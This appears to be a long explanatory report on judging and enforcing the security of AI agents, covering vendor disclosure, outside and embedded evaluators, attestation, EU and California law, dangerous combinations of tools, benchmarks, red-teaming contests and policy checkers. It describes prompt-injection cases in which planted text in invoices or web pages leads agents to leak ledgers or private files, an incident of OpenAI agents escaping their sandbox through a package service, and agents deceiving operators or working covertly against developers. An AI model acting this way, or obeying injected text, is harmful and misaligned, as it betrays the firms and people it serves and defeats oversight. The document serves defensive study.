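Updates are hard to follow because vendors change hosted software all the time. When Microsoft repaired the gap in Copilot's audit log in 2025, it had no plans to tell customers, according to Korman, who reported the flaw. A customer can watch for changes by sending the same test requests every week and comparing failure rates. Suppose the rate moves from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the customer needs about

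$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests before the change and as many after it. A jump from 2 to 20 percent shows up with about 45 requests each time, but a doubling from 2 to 4 percent takes more than 1,100. Few customers will test that much, so they will notice when an update breaks something but probably not when it makes a rare failure twice as common.

### The AI Agent Index

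It is easier to measure how much vendors publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents as of the end of 2025, selected from 95 candidates found through searches with language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act through tools and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to attract many searches or GitHub stars, or have a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a recognized group of leading AI companies. It had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. The index covers 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work.

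The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering the product, the company, the technical design, the user's control over the agent, its interactions with other systems, and safety. They used public documents and corrections from developers, and did not test the agents.

They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56 percent) were empty, compared with about 8 percent of the rest. The office platforms, which are the most similar to the invoice assistant, had the most gaps, with 66 percent of their fields in this category empty.

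| Public information | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| A program for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Detailed traces of actions, with the model's reasoning | 10 |
| Sandboxing or virtual machines | 9 |
| Defenses against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

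A vendor with an empty field may still have tested its agent and shown the results to large customers in confidence. Office platforms also tend to publish compliance certificates, and only 5 of the 30 agents had none. But a certificate of general security practice doesn't show how an agent would handle a forged invoice. HubSpot, whose Breeze platform lets firms build agents from templates, named the company that tested it by trying to break in, but didn't publish the method or results. Staufer and colleagues add that in such products, neither the platform nor its business customer can fully see what the other contributes.

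The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information on capabilities and little on safety. The selection rules have changed since, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved.

### What testing from outside can miss

Outsiders can try to fill these gaps by testing the product, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, so the auditor can search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to see what it might still do. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results, which can help the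 auditor decide where to look.

An auditor who can only put questions to a layered system can't study its components separately. If an assistant ignores hostile text in an invoice, the model may have resisted it or a filter may have caught it. In Anthropic's harder coding test, the probes cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. An outsider testing the complete product could have measured only the lower rate, not how much the probes had contributed to it.

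Tests can also miss rare failures. If 1,000 independent tests all pass, an auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, but only for the kinds of request tested.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Outputs are concrete evidence about a particular system, whereas a document may not match what is running. Testing from outside also works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This position is compatible with the view that black-box access alone is not sufficient. For a hosted assistant, though, evidence from outputs goes out of date whenever the vendor changes a filter or routes requests to a different model.

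### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a nearly finished model shortly before release. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave broader access to METR, the nonprofit that later investigated OpenAI's escaped agents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and the raw text of those models' reasoning.

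Other reviews had tighter terms. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers have to weigh a review differently when its subject could have blocked its publication.

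The Hugging Face break-in strengthened the case for checking more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

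On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to its own risk assessors'. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in them.

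The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. It shared METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they are taking on trust, though they can't check the reasoning. This is better than a review that a company can quietly stop, but it doesn't replace published evidence.

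OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each agreement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the full terms of one.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
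| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably a later test of its monitors | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and on time to respond |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

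Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and facilities. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the pilot and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.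 OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

For a firm that wants to know whether its invoice assistant is safe, what the evaluators assess matters more than the Slack messages. OpenAI describes its first assessments as focusing on models "during training and internal use". Internal use includes agents with tools, so evaluators may learn a lot about OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors. But the published scopes don't include a customer's product with its connectors, stored memories and permissions. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. She also said that assessing a complete agent is still expensive. Every customer also connects different tools, so one customer's audit may be of little use to another.

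### Private Cloud Compute

Readers of an embedded evaluator's report have to trust the evaluator. Apple has tried to let outsiders check some claims themselves. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the servers need to read those requests unencrypted, because methods for computing on encrypted data don't yet scale to language models. Apple therefore set out to prove which software reads the requests.

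Apple publishes the software image of every production build and records the image's fingerprint in a public log that allows additions but no changes. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and signs a statement of the result (an attestation). The user's phone checks the attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it. If a server ran altered software, phones would not send it anything unless Apple listed the altered version in the log, and then researchers could download that version and find the change. Willison (2024) considered this the most impressive part of the design because it also covers future changes to the code.

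According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can check the images against the log, start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple also released source code for some important components. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code and $100,000 for a way to run code without attestation.

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced. The servers use Intel and NVIDIA processors and a Google security chip. Apple still controls the PCC software and keeps a ledger of the machines in the system, according to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source host stack, the software that runs beneath Apple's, so that outsiders can inspect it too.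 Users must now trust more manufacturers, because an attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it.

Meta and Google have announced comparable services. Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, handles AI requests in WhatsApp and is designed to use attestation and a third-party log of software fingerprints. Google's Private AI Compute followed in November 2025. It also uses attestation and isolated hardware, but at launch outsiders had to rely more on Google's technical description and a review by the security company NCC Group than on software images they could run themselves. Apple's service was the most open of the three to independent checking.

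An attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code is free of flaws. Publishing the code gives researchers a chance to find them. An attestation proves even less about the model's behavior. A fingerprint of the model's weights can show that they haven't changed since yesterday, but not whether the model will follow instructions in a forged invoice. Apple's research tools run demonstration models, so they are better suited to checking privacy than to checking the answers. The attestation doesn't cover what happens to a request after it leaves the attested servers through a connector.

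PCC also keeps no data about a request after answering it. This protects the user's privacy, but it removes records that an investigator would want after an incident. Outsiders can learn a lot about how PCC is built, but they can learn almost nothing about what it did on a particular day unless the user's device or another service kept a record. The invoice assistant needs to keep records, even though this reduces privacy, because the firm will want to trace a payment months later.

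### Why providers withhold detail

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it redacted METR's report to protect information that could speed up other developers.

The security argument for withholding details is strongest for flaws that haven't been fixed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give software companies the same opportunity. The argument also has some force for learned filters, because an attacker with a copy of a filter can practice against it in private, as adaptive attacks on published defenses showed.

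The case for secrecy is much weaker for other things customers want to know. A conventional security design should hold even if the attacker knows everything but the keys, so a vendor gives attackers little help by disclosing which tools an assistant has, what it logs and when the model changed. Secrecy about missing log entries mostly protects the vendor. Vendors have a fair commercial reason not to publish training methods, but a firm deciding whether to connect an assistant to its ledger has little need to know them.

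### What the law requires

Regulators can demand information that a vendor won't publish, if a law covers the system. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on a model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request documents and evaluate a model itself, through a programming interface or with access to source code. The Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets, and it exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties.

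Those duties concern the model. For a complete system, the Act requires records of what the system did only if it is high-risk, a category that includes software for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. High-risk systems must log relevant events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as toys.

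Suppose a vendor sells an applicant-screening tool that uses one company's model and another's cloud platform. The vendor is the provider, so it must build the logging and write the documentation. The employer that uses the tool is the deployer. The model's developer has separate duties for general-purpose models, and component suppliers must agree in writing to give the vendor the information and technical access it needs. An employer that uses a general office assistant to screen applicants can itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, even though it can see little of how the assistant works.

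The phrase "under their control" allows the vendor, the cloud company and the employer to each keep their share of the records without anyone having the whole sequence. An agent's memories can also outlast logs kept for six months.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also focuses on models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR has a similar right to disclose Anthropic's redactions, but the Act requires the developer itself to describe them.

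Neither law requires anyone to keep a trace of the invoice assistant's work. Preparing payments to suppliers isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and California's law is about catastrophic harm. Accounting rules will normally make the firm keep the invoice and the payment record, but not the text the model read while preparing the payment. If a vendor runs the assistant, the firm's right to see that text depends mostly on its contract, so the firm has to ask for that right before anything goes wrong.

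## Can the security of the whole be judged from its parts?

Evidence about a system usually covers its parts separately. The firm might have a safety report on the model, a certificate for the cloud platform and its own review of each connector. Even if all of these are favorable, the invoice assistant can still email the ledger to a stranger. It has permission to read the ledger because it has to compare figures, and to send email because it has to ask suppliers about missing details. Neither connector has a rule about sending ledger data by email, so both would be working as specified.

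*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) calls this the compositional authorization gap. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case in which one tool queries a database and another updates projects on GitHub. Its vetting policy rejects any tool that both reads sensitive data and communicates with outsiders. Neither tool does both, so both pass. The policy is violated only when an agent queries the database and then posts an update, which can expose the records to outsiders. If the agent posts first, it has no records to leak yet, so a reviewer has to consider the order of steps as well as the list of tools.

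The number of possible tool combinations grows quickly with the number of tools and steps. A system with $n$ tools has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and, if tools can repeat, $n^k$ ordered sequences of $k$ steps. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs, 8,000 three-step sequences and 64 million six-step sequences. A 21st tool adds 20 pairs and 1,261 three-step sequences. These counts exclude the arguments of each call, which can determine whether an email is legitimate or leaks data.

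Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the problem a formal statement. Let $\text{cl}(A)$ be everything a system can achieve starting from a set of capabilities $A$. Call reading the ledger $r$, sending email $s$ and leaking the ledger $x$, and suppose that $x$ requires both $r$ and $s$. Then

$$\text{cl}(\{r\}) = \{r\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{s\}) = \{s\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{r,s\}) = \{r,s,x\}.$$

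The two parts can together reach the forbidden result, though neither can alone. Spera concludes that checking components one by one gives no formal guarantee about the system they form. He grants that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He also found that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Such dependencies are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how many were dangerous.

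Computing $\text{cl}(A)$ is fast even for a large system, once somebody has listed what each combination of capabilities makes possible. That list is hard to write for tools that accept free text and run code.

### How many combinations are dangerous?

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry of skills. The study described each of 1,520 skills by up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Individually, 651 skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills did.

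That rate is inflated, because the scanner matches patterns in code and documentation and is often wrong. A person reviewed 200 of the matches with help from two language models and confirmed only about 18 percent, after weighting. Wang and colleagues estimate from this that roughly 4 percent of the pairs carry a real risk. At that rate, someone who installed 20 of these skills at random could expect seven or eight risky pairs, even though every skill had passed inspection. The combination in the invoice example, reading files and sending data, is common in ordinary office work. It accounted for 72 percent of the flagged pairs, but only 2 of the 20 matches that the reviewer checked for it were real risks.

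Installed skills determine what an agent can do, but a risky pair of skills does harm only if the model uses it. Wang and colleagues asked three Claude models, nine times each, to download outside code and run it. Haiku 4.5 did so every time, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Opus 4.7 downloaded the code eight times but never ran it. In a separate test of six models from other companies, installing a risky pair didn't make the models more willing. They agreed to the same request in 11 of 18 trials with the pair installed and in 17 of 18 with no skills installed.

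*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) seems to find the opposite. In its case study, an agent with one skill for reading email and another for sending it leaked private data after reading a hostile message. The attack failed when the researchers removed the sending skill, which they take as confirmation that the risk is structural. But removing the only way to send data would stop a leak however the model behaved. The two results are consistent if a leak requires both a path for the data and a model that uses it. A firm can therefore reduce the risk by addressing either condition, but reviewing only the connectors or testing only the model checks just one of them.

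### Harm that no single step shows

Combinations can also be harmful when no data leaves the firm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes aggregation inference, in which an agent combines individually permitted facts to infer one that the user was not supposed to learn. An employee might be allowed to see travel bookings, meeting titles and payments to law firms. An assistant that searches all three could work out that the company is about to buy a competitor.

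Database designers have long known a version of this problem. A user who is allowed to see only average salaries can sometimes choose two groups whose averages are harmless separately but together reveal one person's salary. Designers respond by tracking past queries or adding random noise to the answers. *Authorization Architectures* points out that neither method transfers directly to agents, which draw on many changing sources and combine them in ordinary language. An access control list doesn't help either, because the employee was allowed to read every source.

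The same property makes incidents hard to recognize afterwards. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines a failure involving two MCP servers, one that fetched web pages and one that could read local files. A user asked for a summary of a page, and the page's text led the agent to read private files and send them out. The paper identifies four failed controls. Untrusted text influenced later actions, one application could use both servers in the same task, the user's consent didn't distinguish a summary from file access, and the audit records showed a series of individually valid actions. The harmful intent was visible only in the combined trace, so each server's operator would have had little reason for concern after reviewing their own logs.

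### Three further difficulties

Established methods for building secure systems rely on assumptions that agents don't meet. Christodorescu and colleagues name four difficulties. One is that agents are supposed to follow some of the instructions they find, which makes injected text hard to rule out. The other three concern the trusted computing base, permissions and where a system enforces its rules.

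A trusted computing base that includes a model's judgment is probabilistic, so the firm has only estimates of how often each part fails. Those estimates are hard to combine. Suppose that the model gives in to a share $p$ of attacks and a filter misses a share $q$. The share that gets past both can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \min(p,q).$$

If both shares are 1 percent, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 percent. Multiplying them gives 0.01 percent, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Even with two accurate test reports, the firm therefore can't determine the combined rate to within a factor of 100.

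Permissions have to fit the user's task, which can change while the agent works. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on entry 745 in a project's issue tracker. The right policy allows the agent only to open that entry and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the entry, so the policy has to change. By this time the agent has read text that outsiders may have written, and that text could influence a model choosing the new permissions. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would forget the earlier conversation.

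The last difficulty is finding a level at which a rule can be enforced. For example, a rule might forbid the assistant to send ledger data to a supplier. If the assistant works through the screen, a program that checks its mouse clicks can't determine what any click means. A network filter may see only encrypted traffic. A program that checks tool calls can read the recipient and text of an email, but might not recognize a ledger entry that the model has paraphrased. Conventional systems divide this work among layers. The operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser, which can distinguish between websites, controls which site receives which cookies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that agents turn a vague request directly into low-level actions, without intermediate layers where such rules could be enforced.

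### Eleven published attacks

Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed 11 attacks on real products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code and the coding agents Devin and Cursor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the same cases and lists the principles each attack violated.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
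| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance (an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base) | 2 |
| Allowance for human error (the design expects users and administrators to make mistakes) | 2 |

Every attack violated at least two principles, and one of them was always information flow. Of all the principles, information flow depends most on how parts are connected, so this result fits the view that the main problem is how parts are combined.

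The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Christodorescu and colleagues chose the cases to show a variety of flaws, so the counts don't measure how common each flaw is. They also define information flow broadly. In one case, they count an agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source as a violation, and by that standard, every indirect prompt injection is one. The other rows are probably too low. The paper's text links the Cursor attack to four principles, but the table lists only two. The attack also required a developer to have turned off approval prompts, but the table doesn't count it under human error.

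The review deals mainly with agents and their tools, but attackers can also combine flaws from different layers of the stack. Banerjee and colleagues argue that ordinary software and hardware flaws can make attacks on models easier, and that defenses within the model can't repair them. Teams that review each layer separately tend to underrate such combinations. One team may rate a model weakness as minor because exploiting it requires access that outsiders lack, while another rates a software flaw as minor because it gives outsiders only that access. Each rating is reasonable for the part alone, but when both parts run in the same system, an outsider can use the software flaw to exploit the model weakness.

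### How people assess a whole system

Assessment usually starts with threat modeling, in which a team draws the system, marks its trust boundaries and lists what an attacker might want and how they might get it. This is the only common method that covers the firm's particular combination of tools before anything runs. But it covers only the threats the team thinks of, and it goes out of date when somebody adds a connector. Standard lists of threats help. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes one that the security organization OWASP published for agents in December 2025, which puts hijacking of the agent's goal first and gives poisoned memory a separate entry.

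Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads an agent's Python code and its MCP configuration. In a test on 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, raised no false alarms but found only 10 and 11 of the vulnerabilities, mostly because they have few rules about agents. The comparison favors the new tool somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues built the test themselves and included configuration files that the older scanners don't interpret. Their scanner follows data only within a single function, so if one function reads the ledger and another sends the email, it can't trace the data between them.

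Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, ran another analyzer, AgentSecGraph, on 67 public code repositories for agents. It found 23,866 operations that could affect security, such as running a command or writing a file. It found evidence that an outside input might influence 41 percent of these operations, and signs of a safeguard around 13 percent. The analyzer traced an input for 84 percent of file writes, but for only 11 percent of calls to external tools and 2 percent of browser actions, so it recovered the least information where an agent connects to other systems. It recovered no information about the privileges with which any operation would run.

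Finding a sensitive operation also does not establish a vulnerability. Cui reproduced 22 of the behaviors in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 did not qualify because of safeguards or limits on use. Cui reports that the tool preserved 91 percent of the context for a human reviewer in nine test cases, but gives no detection rate to compare with Agent Audit's.

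Test suites run the assembled agent. AgentDojo, released in 2024, was an early suite that let the agent complete whole tasks with tools, in simulated banking, office, travel and Slack environments. It began with 97 tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Bad Memory*. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal in version 1.2.1. The suite measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

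Current models can score perfectly on the attacks that come with AgentDojo, but this may be partly because they hesitate to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the transcripts showed that the model often put off financial actions when the request was vague. To get a more informative result, the testers had to tell the model that it had enough information to act. A firm that gives its invoice assistant the same instruction, so that it stops asking questions, can't rely on the perfect score.

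Testing with fixed attacks can also make defenses look stronger than they are. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses on five models with attacks that adapt to the system under test. One filter had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, but let 28 percent of the adapted ones succeed. Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user let the material the agent read determine the action than when the user named the action. A request to draft a payment for an invoice falls between these cases, because it names the action but leaves the account number to the document.

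AgentDojo's successors are more realistic. Ma and colleagues describe AgentDyn, which uses more open-ended tasks, and DTap, which simulates more than 50 environments modeled on products such as Google Workspace and PayPal. *Bad Memory* points out that AgentDojo tests one session at a time. It would miss a note that enters memory today and misdirects a payment next month. No public suite contains the firm's own mixture of connectors, permissions and stored documents, so a good score is evidence only about a similar system.

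Large red-teaming contests use human attackers instead of fixed attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in 3.4 percent of attempts. They broke every model repeatedly on every type of forbidden behavior. The 2026 contest reported by Dziemian and colleagues had a similar average success rate, about 3 percent, but it used different models and scenarios, so the two figures don't show whether agents have become safer. Some attack strategies in the second contest worked across 21 of its 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The organizers plan to repeat the contest every quarter because a published set of attacks soon loses its value as a test.

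| Method | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | The firm's own design, on paper | Threats nobody thought of; later changes |
| Static analysis | Code and configuration | Paths between functions and services; what the model will do |
| Test suites | A working agent in a simulated office | Attacks that adapt; effects in later sessions; the firm's own tools |
| Red-teaming contests | Working agents under human attack | Scenarios the organizers didn't build; how much remains unfound |

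A firm that used all four would know much more than one that only read its suppliers' reports, but it still couldn't conclude from a clean result that no dangerous combination remains.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance drew a cautious conclusion from this in their May 2026 guidance. They sort the risks of agents into five categories:

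- privilege, where an agent has too much access or an impostor uses its identity
- design and configuration, such as unvetted components and poor separation between environments
- behavior, where an agent misreads its goal, takes a harmful shortcut or deceives its operators
- structure, where failures spread through connected agents and tools
- accountability, where nobody can establish which decision caused a result.

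The guidance's structure category addresses composition most directly. In its invented example, several agents plan, search and act for one another. A small flaw in the orchestration makes them hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, and later agents accept made-up results as true. One of them then selects a malicious tool, which spreads false information and exposes sensitive documents. The agencies say that such failures arise "not from a single bug, but from the system's interconnected structure". The example is plausible, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen. It also contains several ordinary defects, including missing validation and an unvetted tool, and fixing any of them might have limited the damage.

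The agencies consider component-level analysis insufficient and recommend system-theoretic methods from safety engineering, mainly System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, or to take it too early, too late or for too long. Creating a payment draft, for example, is unsafe if the account number comes only from the invoice. This condition involves retrieval, memory and the finance system, so a review of any one of them would probably miss it. A companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), applies similar reasoning to past incidents.

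Engineers use STPA for complex machinery because it can find dangerous combinations of parts that each work correctly. But analysts need to know the control structure, and an agent chooses some of its own steps at run time. Analysts also need information about vendors' components that customers often can't get. The guidance cites no trial of STPA on AI agents.

Its most restrictive advice is that organizations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expand their use in stages. The agencies say that gaps in current evaluations can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The work of an assistant that reads the ledger and prepares payments is hard to call non-sensitive, even if a manager signs every draft. Many firms already use agents for such work, so they are either ignoring the advice or relying on other controls.

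### The case for established security engineering

The same guidance also supports a more optimistic view, because it recommends handling AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks on the grounds that AI systems are still IT systems. Engineers have long built secure systems from parts they don't trust. An operating system runs unvetted programs in a huge number of combinations, and nobody has to predict what they will do together, because it checks each request for a file or a device when the request arrives. Similarly, if the finance system releases no money without a manager's signature, that rule holds for all 8,000 three-step sequences, and nobody has to test them one by one.

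*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* develops this argument by treating the model as untrusted and requiring a small, predictable component to check every action against an explicit policy. People can read and analyze such a policy before an attack. They can also tighten it safely, since removing a permission never allows something that the policy used to forbid. Model training offers no such assurance, because a new version can improve on average and still fail in a case that the old one handled.

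The number of pairs does not have to be an obstacle either. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that analyzed 13 million pairs of Android apps, and their own checker takes less than a millisecond when a user installs a skill. Security researchers have studied the composition problem since at least the 1980s, when Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each keep secret activity from affecting what ordinary users see, yet lose that property when connected. In response, researchers looked for stronger properties that do survive connection.

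Defenders of this view also have to explain how OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that specialists had built to contain them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to failures of complete mediation, information flow and least privilege in the shared package service. On this account, the implementation fell short of sound principles.

That diagnosis is fair, but it was made afterwards. A package service that fetches packages and a sandbox that blocks direct connections can each pass inspection. Finding the problem beforehand required someone to ask what the two would allow together, and OpenAI had recently rebuilt the service without closing the gap. A reviewer could have learned from the principles what kind of problem to look for, but not every place where it might occur.

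Established engineering works best for rules that people can state exactly and enforce at a point that no action can bypass. "No payment without a signature" is such a rule, but "Do not share sensitive data" becomes one only when somebody defines "sensitive" for every document and recipient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such instructions into formal policies as an unsolved problem, because natural language is ambiguous and any automatic check of the translation is only probably correct. The firm can therefore be confident that no money leaves without a manager's approval, whatever the assistant reads, but less confident that the draft the manager approves has the right account number.

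## Which limits can be enforced outside the model, and at what cost?

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to extend firm limits like the manager's signature to the rest of what an agent does. They assume the model may be misled and could propose any action, so ordinary software decides whether to carry out each one.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized. The designs below differ mainly in what the software checks besides the credential.

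### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker's policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. For the invoice request, the policy might let the agent search the ledger for this supplier's number and create drafts. If the policy has no rule for email, an instruction in the invoice to email the ledger to a stranger fails, however the attacker words it.

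A language model drafts the policy from the employee's request before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then compares the old policy $P$ with the new one $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, an update takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

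Any other update needs approval. A misled model can therefore request permission to send email but can't grant itself that permission. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

The guarantee covers only whether permissions grow, not whether the first policy was right or every permitted call is harmless. Suppose the first policy allows payment drafts to any account, and the model then narrows it to the account number on a forged invoice. The new set of calls is smaller, so the solver accepts the update. Progent lets administrators set rules that the model's policies can't override, so a firm can guard against this with a fixed list of approved accounts.

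Progent cut the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, the suite of simulated office and banking tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second suite, ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both suites. In these tests, every proposed policy expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of updates needed approval. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

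*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) bases its rules on attributes such as the agent's role and trust level, the tool, the destination address and earlier events in the session. A firm could therefore forbid an agent to email outsiders once it has read the ledger, a combination that a review of each tool separately would miss. A central server makes the decisions for many agents. It can apply a fixed rule, use a language model or refer the call to a person, but only the fixed rules give the same answer every time. Developers need to change about ten lines of code to add the system to an existing agent. Luo and colleagues do not measure how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it disrupts.

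### Planning before reading

A system can also keep hostile text away from the part that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced a design of this kind called CaMeL. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the agent first writes a program to carry out the user's request. Other software can then analyze that program with established methods before and while it runs.

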